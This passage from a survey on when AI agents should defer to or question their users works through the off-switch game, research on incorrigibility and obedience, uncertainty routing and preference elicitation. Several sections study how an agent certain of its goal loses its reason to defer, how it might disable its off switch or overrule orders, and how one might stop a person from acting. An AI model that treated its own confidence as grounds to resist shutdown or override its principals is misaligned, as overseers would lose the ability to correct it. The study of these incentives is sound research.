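A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. If the agent waits for the person's decision, it therefore gets U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. If it doesn't wait, it must choose between acting and stopping before it knows which case it is in, and the better choice gives an average of max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse on average, for the same reason that free information cannot hurt an ideal agent, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

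Suppose an agent that manages someone's spending is considering cancelling a streaming subscription. Cancelling is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Cancelling at once is therefore worth 6 − 8, or −2, on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, if the person would allow the cancellation only when it is worth +10.

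Now let the person give the wrong answer with probability *p*, whichever answer is right. They will block a good cancellation some of the time and let a bad one through some of the time, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 20 × p = 6 − 14p

Waiting beats doing nothing as long as *p* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At *p* = 0.5 the person's answer is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth −1, halfway between acting and doing nothing. Deferring helps only if the person's answer depends on U.

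The surer an agent is that its action is good, the more reliable a person must be for the agent to gain by deferring. If cancelling is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*p*. Waiting is now better only if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

A fixed error rate is rather crude, since people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead let the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person blocks 12 per cent of good cancellations but lets through only 2 per cent of the bad ones. In the 0.9 case waiting is then worth about 7.9, which beats 7. With β = 10 it is worth about 6.3, and the agent does better to go ahead. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,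 the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's approval responds to U, and P(C) is the probability that they overrule what the agent would have done by itself. The agent has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or the person is more responsive, and less reason when it is more confident in its own choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption about the distribution, allows any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice still depends on only five statistics.

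Sometimes the agent should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about its goal and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

### The person may know a preference or a fact

U combines everything that makes the cancellation good or bad. The person might want to keep the subscription because a favourite series is coming back, which is a preference, or because their mother uses the account, which is a private fact. In both cases the person knows the reason to keep it and the agent doesn't, so the calculation is the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even an agent that knew someone's utility function exactly might lack a fact that the person has, and choose something the person knows to be disastrous.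 Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated assistance games in which the human sees a state of the world that the assistant doesn't, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*.

Suppose instead that the problem is a cancellation fee in the contract. If the person has forgotten the fee, the agent learns nothing about it by waiting for their answer. If they remember it, the calculation favours asking them, even though the agent could have read the contract. The argument gives an agent a reason to ask whenever the person knows something relevant that the agent doesn't. It does not by itself distinguish questions about preferences from questions about facts, so it equally supports an agent that asks customers for their ticket numbers.

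The game leaves out the agent's other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an important limitation, because an agent with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. When the question is about a fact in a contract, anyone would want the agent to consult the contract, but without disabling the switch. If the contract settles the matter and the person answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, reading it is worth 6 and waiting for the person is worth 5.3. No document settles how much someone wants to watch the new series.

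Permission is missing from the payoffs, as it was from the value-of-information formula: cancelling is worth U with or without the person's approval.

### An assistant that learns by watching

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both of them gain a point for every block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for every mistake.

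The researchers first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. These assistants mainly learned to do very little, because most of the blocks they placed early in training were wrong. The best one built only 7 per cent of the house. It earned points only for its own blocks, and the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

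AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and can check who has won, whereas an assistant isn't told which blocks are right or what the person will do. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore predicts a good next action, the likely future score, the type of block that belongs at each position, and the person's next move. It uses the last two predictions to simulate the results of each action, averaging over the houses the person might be building.

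Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant that they had trained to imitate a human helper, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on examples of good answers. With a simulated builder, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

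Sixteen people then built a house with each assistant, with an expert human helper, and alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Nobody had programmed it to do this; it treated the correction as evidence about the plan, as the theory predicts.

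The assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so the experiment doesn't directly test asking questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which messages are the actions, a hidden task description is the goal, and a second model plays the user. They expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions because it would be rewarded for the result of the whole conversation, but they haven't tested this.

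Asking a person one question can settle what their goal is when watching them can't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an observer who sees someone take an action that is best for both their real goal and another one. However rational the person is, the observer's confidence in the real goal stays below 1. For example, suppose someone who wants to cancel a subscription opens the billing page, while someone who wants to upgrade is equally likely to open the billing page or the plans page. An agent that starts with even odds and sees the person open the billing page can become at most two-thirds confident that they want to cancel. If both kinds of customer always opened the billing page, the agent would learn nothing from seeing them do so.

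### When the person makes mistakes

An agent that learns from a person's instructions can notice when some of them are bad. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person cares about, then does what best fits that estimate. They prove that the ideal version of the second robot never does worse on average, and does better unless the person always gives the optimal order. Occasional mistakes average out over many orders. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that were right.

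An answer to a question is a kind of order, so by the same result an agent would overrule some of the answers it gets. Whether it should depends on how good its model of the person is. The traveller in the earlier example moved to a flight with a 90-dollar fee and a change of planes because her daughter was on it. An agent that considers only fares, connections and arrival times will find no sensible set of priorities that makes that flight the best choice, so it will treat the order as a mistake and refuse it. Milli and colleagues likewise find that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras is more obedient.

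They conclude that designers should err on the side of giving the robot too many considerations. They also suggest a way to notice when some are missing. A robot that picks the priorities that make the orders so far most likely should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it would refuse that order, its list of considerations is probably incomplete. In the traveller's case, a sensible agent would take the strange request as a reason to ask.

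CIRL also assumes that the person knows θ, but people are often still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn their own preferences by trying things. An assistant that accounted for this learning helped all four kinds of imperfect learner in the experiment. One that treated every choice as a near-optimal expression of settled preferences sometimes produced worse results than having no assistant.

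### When the agent starts from the wrong beliefs

All of these calculations use the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the true probabilities for the subscription are 0.6 and 0.4, but the agent puts them at 0.99 and 0.01. It expects 9.7 from cancelling at once and, if it believes the person errs 5 per cent of the time, about 9.4 from waiting, so it cancels. Under the true probabilities, cancelling is worth −2 and waiting is worth 5.3. An agent that gives the bad case no probability at all is even worse off, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

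*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which errors in the agent's reward function remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than on the agent being right about everything it believes about people.

An agent can be too uncertain about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of their game where the agent gets a noisy signal of the person's preferences. More doubt made the agent more willing to wait, but the outcome was best when its doubt matched the real uncertainty. Beyond that point, added deference made the agent less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. The agent's uncertainty therefore needs to be roughly accurate, which is hard to achieve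 when it has just started working with a user.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the person and the agent separate observations, so each may know something the other doesn't. The agent can then have good reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

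In the flight example, leaving at two instead of six is worth either 150 or 30 dollars to the traveller, with equal probability, and only the traveller knows which. The fee of 90 dollars applies half the time, and only the agent knows when. If the agent always asks "Shall I book the two o'clock flight?", the traveller who values it at 150 says yes. The one who values it at 30 says no, because the flight would be worth 30 with no fee and −60 with one, an average of −15. Always asking therefore yields 52.50 dollars on average. The agent does better if it books at once when there is no fee and asks only when there is one, which yields an average of 60 dollars.

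Instead of skipping the question, the agent can say whether the fee applies when it asks. The traveller can then decide correctly every time, so always asking also yields 60 dollars, less the trouble of answering. A person's judgement is worth deferring to only if the agent passes on what it has found, so agents should usually do their research before they ask and include the results in the question.

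### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The argument that gives an agent a reason to defer also takes that reason away. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm for people of limited rationality that an agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. As the agent in the subscription example becomes surer that it should cancel, it gains less from waiting:

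| Agent's probability that cancelling is right | Gain from waiting for someone who never errs | Error rate above which waiting doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its goal neither gains nor loses by waiting for a person who never makes mistakes, but it does lose by waiting for anyone else. If answering makes the person even 0.1 worse off, the agent should stop asking once it is 99.5 per cent sure.

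An agent that defers less as it becomes more certain of its goal is partly right about when to ask questions, since people don't want to answer the same one repeatedly. This is more worrying as the basis for human control, because the most confident agents have the least reason to listen, whether or not they are correct. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead bases deference on learned rewards. At each step its agent either acts or asks, and its incentive to accept oversight comes from rewards it has learned for doing so, not from built-in doubt about what the person wants. The off-switch game is a special case with a single step. Such an agent could in principle keep deferring after its doubts had gone, but only to the extent that its training rewarded the right kind of asking.

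Certainty is also easier to reach in an assistance game than in real life, because θ never changes. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that the person who was happy to lose the subscription changes their mind. Ignoring the chance that they change it back, an agent that was once certain should be about 89 per cent sure after six months. Waiting for a reliable answer is then worth about 2.3, so the agent has a reason to ask again.

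## How can an agent tell whether the user or the world holds the answer?

An agent that is unsure what to do next can ask the person it works for, check a database, a policy or a calculation, or go ahead without doing either. Li and colleagues call this "uncertainty routing". The off-switch argument doesn't help with this choice because it doesn't distinguish facts from preferences.

A single confidence score doesn't help much either. An agent might be only 50 per cent sure of its next step because "later" could mean tonight or tomorrow, or because it hasn't read the fare rules. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 measures of uncertainty on five language models, using 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. Measured uncertainty rose when several answers were acceptable, as in "Name one of the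 two main factions in the English Civil War", although either faction would do. When the question was too vague, the models almost never asked what it meant. They picked one reading and kept to it, so they looked more certain than they did on questions they got wrong.

### Varying the question instead of the model

Statisticians often distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model hasn't learned and could be removed by more training, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and would remain after any amount of training. A standard way to separate them is to train several copies of a model from different starting points and compare their predictions. If the predictions differ, the copies haven't learned enough, but if every copy gives even odds, the question has no definite answer. But training several copies of a large language model would cost far too much.

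Hou, Liu and colleagues keep a single model and vary the question instead (*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, 2023). A language model writes several clarifications of the question, and the main model answers each clarified version. For "Who is the president of this country?", the clarifications name different countries. If the answers differ between clarifications, the question was ambiguous. If the model gives inconsistent answers even to a single clarified version, it lacks knowledge.

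The method was tested on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries, some of them ambiguous. In 71.7 per cent of pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question, it gave the ambiguous question the higher score (a measure known as AUROC). Guessing would get 50 per cent, and the best older method tested got 55.4.

### Splitting the uncertainty about the next action

Li and colleagues' own method, PROUR (for "proactive uncertainty routing"), compares actions instead of answers. A language model writes K readings of what the user wants. For each reading *k*, it gives every candidate action *a* a probability p_k(a). Averaging over the readings gives

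p̄(a) = (1/K) Σ p_k(a)

The agent's total uncertainty about its next action is the entropy of this average, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a), in bits. Let R be the average entropy that remains within a reading, and let D be the rest:

R = (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

D = H(p̄) − R

The total is therefore D + R. To see that D measures disagreement, replace the p̄(a) in front of the logarithm by the average it stands for. H(p̄) becomes −(1/K) Σ Σ p_k(a) log₂ p̄(a), summed over readings and actions, and subtracting R gives

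D = (1/K) Σ Σ p_k(a) · log₂ [p_k(a) / p̄(a)]

D is the average distance, in an information-theoretic sense, between each reading's probabilities and the overall average. It is zero if every reading gives the same probabilities, and it grows as they differ more. D is also how much the agent can expect to learn about its next action by finding out which reading is right, and R is the uncertainty it would still have afterwards. The agent should therefore ask the user if D is high, check the world if D is low and R is high, and act if both are low.

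Suppose the agent has two equally likely readings of "move me to a later flight":

| What the readings imply | Total | D | R | The agent should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One means booking tonight's flight, the other tomorrow's | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ask the user |
| Both leave an even choice between changing the ticket and cancelling it to buy another | 1 | 0 | 1 | Check the world |
| Both mean fetching the reservation first | 0 | 0 | 0 | Act |

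When the two readings point to different flights, each has an entropy of 0 because it fixes the action. Their average gives each flight a probability of one half, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the readings. When both readings leave the agent evenly split between the same two flights, each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the average, so D is 0. Asking the customer what they meant wouldn't help in that case, but the fare rules might settle the choice. Total entropy alone can't distinguish these two cases because it is 1 bit in both. When both readings begin with fetching the reservation, the agent can take that step without yet knowing which flight the customer wants.

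The cases can also combine. If tonight's flight and tomorrow's each had two equally likely ticket options, D and R would both be 1. PROUR then asks the user first, since the answer may determine what is worth looking up.

D improves on information gain because it excludes uncertainty about the goal that doesn't affect the next action. But like information gain, it doesn't account for the stakes. It also counts differences between harmless steps. If one reading of the request calls for searching tonight's flights and the other for searching tomorrow's, D is 1 and the agent asks, even though it could run both searches in a few seconds.

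### Setting the thresholds

The 19,022 uncertain steps that Li and colleagues identified come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled each decision, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. They traced 89.1 per cent of the uncertain steps to the world and 10.9 per cent to the user. The information most often missing was an identifier, such as a reservation number (6,438 steps), followed by the current state of an order or booking (3,880), the details of a tool call (2,356) and the user's unstated wishes (2,075).

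At each step, PROUR has a model write five readings, each without access to the others, and propose four actions under each. It pools the valid actions and scores each one under every reading by how likely the model is to produce it. This takes 30 model calls.

The agent also needs to know what counts as "high". Li and colleagues labelled 240 steps from shop conversations: 60 where the agent should ask the user, 90 where it should check the world and 90 where it should act. They tried every pair of thresholds from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.01, and the best pair was 0.25 for D and 0.20 for R. With these thresholds, one differing reading out of five is enough to prompt a question, because D is about 0.72 bits when four readings fix one action and the fifth fixes another.

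They then tested the thresholds on 240 steps from airline conversations. For comparison, they simply prompted the same model to choose between asking, checking and acting. A confusion matrix compares each router's choices with the correct ones to show where it went wrong. F1 summarises the matrix by combining, for each choice, how often the router was right when it made that choice and what share of the steps that called for it the router caught. The average F1 over the three choices was 74.0 per cent for PROUR and 54.2 per cent for the prompted router.

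The labelled steps needed the user much more often than steps in ordinary conversations do. Among those with any uncertainty, the user held the answer in 40 per cent, against 10.9 per cent in the annotated runs. On the shop steps, PROUR's F1 for asking the user was 0.68. If 68 per cent of its questions there were warranted and it caught 68 per cent of the steps that needed one, it would have asked needlessly at about 11 per cent of the other steps. At the same rates, in conversations where 10.9 per cent of steps need the user, it would ask 74 warranted questions and 94 needless ones per 1,000 steps.

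The best thresholds also depend on the model. When Li and colleagues switched the agent's model from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-32B, the best pair became 0.20 and 0.08. The new agent completed 33.3 per cent of its tasks with the old thresholds and 37.0 per cent with the new ones.

### How much routing helps

Li and colleagues ran PROUR on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent. These are the averages of the two success rates:

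| Method | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.40% | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.60% | 23.5 |
| Can check the world but not ask the user | 22.85% | 30.7 |
| Can ask the user but not check the world | 25.15% | 23.2 |
| Prompted router | 25.75% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.17% | 21.3 |

PROUR did best and took the fewest steps. But the prompted router, which used the same trained model to write its questions, achieved more than three quarters of PROUR's improvement over the agent alone. PROUR's lead over that router was about four shop tasks and less than one airline task. On airline tasks, the version that never asked the user scored slightly higher than PROUR (30.0 per cent against 29.3). Much better routing therefore improved results only slightly, perhaps because such a weak agent often fails for other reasons.

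Stronger agents also improved, without retraining or new thresholds. Qwen3-32B rose from 25.2 to 40.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 37.1 to 48.2 per cent. On τ³-bench, a newer benchmark that adds telecoms customers, the original agent rose from 17.0 to 29.0 per cent, while the prompted router reached 26.3 per cent. None of these agents is among the strongest of late 2026, which may route better without help.

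Once PROUR has chosen where to look, a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the question. It is the only part that Li and colleagues trained. Its reward is

reward = ℓ(target, after the answer) − ℓ(target, before the question)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each word or word fragment of the target. The target is the user's true goal if the question goes to the user, and the correct next tool call if it goes to the world. During training the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.7. With natural logarithms, that means an answer roughly doubled the probability of each fragment. To stop the model from fishing for information, the simulated user met vague questions such as "Anything else?" with replies like "No, that's all."

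The agent completed 28.2 per cent of its tasks when a trained Qwen3-1.7B wrote the questions, compared with 22.5 per cent without the training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much more capable model, reached 28.8 per cent without any training for the job. But rewarding progress towards the user's whole goal, like rewarding information gain, can favour questions that won't affect what the agent does next.

### Facts that only the user has

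A traveller who hasn't logged in may need to give an email address before the agent can find anything. The agent has to ask for it because it is a private fact. Li and colleagues' labelling instructions nevertheless class missing email addresses, postcodes and order numbers as information the world holds, on the grounds that they are concrete facts and not choices. If PROUR follows those labels, it will run a read-only search for something no tool can find, and the search will return "insufficient evidence".

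The labels therefore separate facts from preferences better than they separate what the user knows from what the system knows. The same problem may inflate the 89.1 per cent figure. Missing identifiers are the largest category, and although Li and colleagues say their example can be resolved by looking up the customer's profile, the agent needs some identifying detail to find that profile, which may have to come from the user.

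The split between user and world doesn't cover authorisation. If the agent would charge the customer's card under every reading, D and R are both zero, so under the rule it acts without asking. Li and colleagues handle authorisation separately, by treating a request for the user's confirmation as one of the agent's ordinary actions when the airline's or shop's policy requires it. This works only where such a policy exists.

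### When every reading misses the point

The readings can all agree and still be wrong. If the model would produce the true reading one time in ten, the probability that five independent attempts all miss it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the other reading settles what to do, the agent will then find no disagreement and go ahead. No number of attempts would help with the traveller whose daughter was on the five o'clock flight if nothing in the conversation hinted at a daughter.

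Hou and colleagues' method of comparing answers worked well once it had the right readings to compare. When they replaced the model's clarifications with the ones supplied with AmbigQA, the score rose from 71.7 to 89.8. On a second dataset, which they built with more obvious ambiguities, it rose from 81.3 to 96.7. Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem of finding the right readings. In a 2026 test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing every step, the same method scored 72.0 on AmbigQA questions, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

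A model may miss a reading of a question even though it could answer that reading correctly. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) examines models that turn questions into database queries. The models left out many readings of ambiguous questions, but they could compute 49 to 66 per cent of the missing ones when someone spelled them out. Even when a model answered every spelled-out version of a question correctly, it gave all the readings of the original only 12 to 28 per cent of the time. Drawing readings separately, as PROUR does, should recover some of the missing ones. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead train models to list the possible readings in one reply, with an answer to each.

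Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), who ran the test with Claude, argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that comparing answers can mislead even when the readings are good. A model that knows little may give the same guess under different readings, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. To test for this, they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, smaller models were up to 4.2 points worse at picking out the ambiguous questions, so the method was partly measuring the model's knowledge rather than the question's ambiguity. Scoring the readings directly, without any answers, raised the average over three datasets from 60.9 to 63.3 and cut the text the models generated by a factor of at least four.

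That is a small gain, and an agent shouldn't decide whether to ask just by counting the possible readings of a request. The world's tallest building may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, so the agent needn't ask a user who only wants its name. Nahum and colleagues accept this where only the immediate answer matters. Their other finding is more of a problem for PROUR. An agent that doesn't know the airline's rules might propose different actions under two readings that mean the same thing, and so question the customer when it should be reading the rules.

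### Having the model state its own uncertainty

Instead of making thirty model calls per step, Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts the model to write down two ratings in a single call. Before choosing an action, the model rates its request uncertainty, *u*, from 0 (the request has exactly one correct interpretation) through 0.5 (it leaves open something the user probably cares about) to 1 (critical details are missing). It then chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help. If *u* is at least 0.5, it must ask for clarification. The prompt also has the model consider whether a real user would be happy with any of the valid options, which is close to the test of imagining two reasonable principals.

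Matsnev tested this on 100 online shopping tasks and 100 household chores in a text simulation. In half of them, he removed something the agent needed, such as a colour, or made a definite instruction vague, as in "put a mug somewhere". The F1 scores measure how well each agent asked when, and only when, something was missing. The agents with one score state only their confidence in each action, though their prompt also tells them to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous.

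| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.177 | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.678 |

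Stating the two numbers separately helped in nine of the ten comparisons. It also beat a version that kept a record of its earlier confidence scores. That version averaged about 0.21 for shopping and 0.50 for household tasks. But an agent that asked every time would score 0.667, because half the tasks were missing something. With separate numbers, only GLM-4.7 beat that score at shopping, and the household average was barely above it. The household results look better when measured by accuracy, since each model judged between 62 and 76 per cent of tasks correctly and an agent that always asked would get half right. At shopping, GPT-OSS-120B asked questions on about a quarter of the incomplete requests and more than three quarters of the complete ones.

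Some of the improvement may come from the prompt's wording, which tells the model to be "meticulous" about anything left open and gives it a firm rule for when to ask. A fairer comparison would give the agent with one score an equally insistent prompt. The extra instructions may also reduce task completion. Across all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, agents with one score completed 28.6 per cent of tasks and agents with two completed 27.0, though with about 2,500 runs of each, a gap that small could be chance.

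Stated confidence also tends to be too high. GPT-5.1's exceeded its actual success rate on every benchmark, by between 24 and 66 percentage points on average. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Those figures measure confidence in actions, but models can be just as overconfident that a request is complete. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. Lowering the threshold for *u* from 0.5 to 0.25 hardly changed the average F1, so a simple adjustment won't fix this.

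Matsnev's method also addresses only half of the routing question. Low confidence in an action doesn't make the agent check anything, and *u* measures whether a request is complete, not whether the user has to complete it. In these benchmarks only the user could supply the missing information, so they don't test whether the agent would also ask for a ticket number it could have looked up.

### Does the split depend on who draws it?

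Li and colleagues call D aleatoric and R epistemic, as Hou and colleagues do. Calling D aleatoric is odd, because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, and D is measured because the user can reduce it by answering. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the distinction breaks down once a chatbot can ask questions. Nothing in the conversation so far will reduce the chatbot's remaining uncertainty, which makes it aleatoric, but the chatbot could ask another question, which makes it epistemic. On a view they take from engineering, the uncertainty stays epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking. The two terms then only distinguish the uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce from the rest.

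Researchers who train several models count disagreement among them as epistemic uncertainty, while Hou and colleagues use almost the same equation and count disagreement as aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments with image classifiers in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were almost perfectly correlated, so in practice they measured the same thing.

Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and say they use the terms only as "operational source labels", one meaning "ask the user" and the other "check the world". Kirchhof and colleagues accept that kind of use as long as researchers define their terms. The split itself is arithmetic, so it holds whatever anyone calls its parts. Whether D points to the user is a practical question, and the airline test suggests that it often does.

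The result still depends on what the modeller includes in a reading. Suppose the agent should change a customer's ticket if the fare is flexible, and otherwise cancel it and buy another, but it doesn't know which kind of fare the customer has. If the readings describe only what the customer wants, both leave that choice open, so D is 0, R is 1, and the agent checks the fare. If the model instead writes "change my flexible ticket" and "replace my fixed ticket", each reading assumes a fare type, so D is 1, R is 0, and the agent asks the customer for a fact that is in the airline's records. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model to infer the goal "without assuming information that has not been provided", so the routing depends on how well the model follows that instruction.

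## How can an agent learn what the principal prefers?

When a choice depends on the principal's preferences, an agent can ask about them, look up what the principal told it earlier, or predict the answer from what it knows about this person and others like them. Looking up or predicting the answer saves the principal's time, but an earlier answer may be out of date, and a predicted answer is one the principal never gave.

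### Asking only what the decision needs

Decision theorists traditionally measure preferences with lottery questions like the one about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Placing a single outcome on someone's scale takes several questions, each with different odds. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) examines whether a pregnant woman should have a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, and which test, a decision with 108 possible outcomes. Measuring every outcome would take hours, and people find such questions hard and often answer them inconsistently. Many doctors had therefore used one set of utilities for everybody and recommended testing to all women over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how each woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

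Chajewska and colleagues treat a new patient's utilities as unknown and start with probabilities estimated from earlier patients. Their program finds the plan that is best on average, then estimates how much the patient can expect to lose by following it instead of the plan that is best for her. If the expected loss is small enough, the program stops. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its probabilities and repeats.

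They tested this on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, estimating the starting probabilities from four fifths of them and advising the rest. The program asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The average utility loss from its advice was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the worst loss was 0.28. A stricter stopping rule raised the average number of questions to between 5.9 and 9.0, and reduced the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015 and the worst loss to 0.087. The answers came from the recorded utilities, and live patients might have answered less consistently.

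A smaller example shows how one question can be enough. Suppose an agent is booking a conference hotel for a traveller who cares about the bill and the length of the walk each morning. Let *w* be the number of dollars the traveller would add to the bill to shorten the walk by a minute. The best hotel is the one that minimizes the bill plus *w* times the length of the walk in minutes.

| Hotel | Bill | Walk | Best if *w* is |
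|---|---|---|---|
| Far | $320 | 30 minutes | below 2.25 |
| Middle | $365 | 10 minutes | between 2.25 and 7 |
| Near | $400 | 5 minutes | above 7 |

The agent thinks *w* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, which rules out the near hotel. The middle hotel costs 45 dollars more than the far one and saves 20 minutes, so the two are equally good when *w* is 45/20, or 2.25. The agent should ask, "Would you pay 45 dollars more to cut 20 minutes off your walk?" If the traveller says no, the far hotel is best. If the traveller says yes, the middle one is best, and the agent can choose it without knowing whether *w* is 2.5 or 4.9.

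Without asking, the agent would use the average *w* of 2.5 and book the middle hotel, whose total is 390, compared with 395 for the far one. Asking lowers the expected total to about 380, so the question is worth about 10 dollars. A question about paying 80 dollars for the same 20 minutes would be worth only 4, because a "no" would leave the agent unsure which hotel was better. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable question of this kind always lies at a point where two plans are equally good. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) points out that the agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking.

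Like REVOIR, the program looks only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) instead describes a system that plans the whole series of questions. In the paper's example, six options form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring options, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. The system doesn't know which two the user likes. It can choose a pair of neighbours, one of which the user will get at random, or a safe alternative worth about 0.75.

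Suppose the system learns that the user likes option six. The other favourite could be five or one, so either pair is worth 0.95 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The average is about 0.73, which is still less than the 0.75 from the safe alternative. No single answer would change the decision, so the one-step method asks nothing and picks the safe alternative. A system that plans ahead takes into account that a few answers together could identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. Planning this way took a lot of computation, so Boutilier had to use rough approximations, which sometimes made the system loop or ask pointless questions.

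### Letting a language model write the questions

These programs needed someone to list the possible outcomes in advance, which is impractical for a general assistant. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 decide what to ask, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It then predicted their judgments on new cases. Some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.

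GPT-4 predicted people's judgments better after asking them yes-or-no questions than after reading a paragraph they had written about their preferences. This held on all three topics, although the result for moral questions could have been chance. People also generally found answering questions less demanding than writing. The paragraphs were sometimes wrong about what people preferred. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu.

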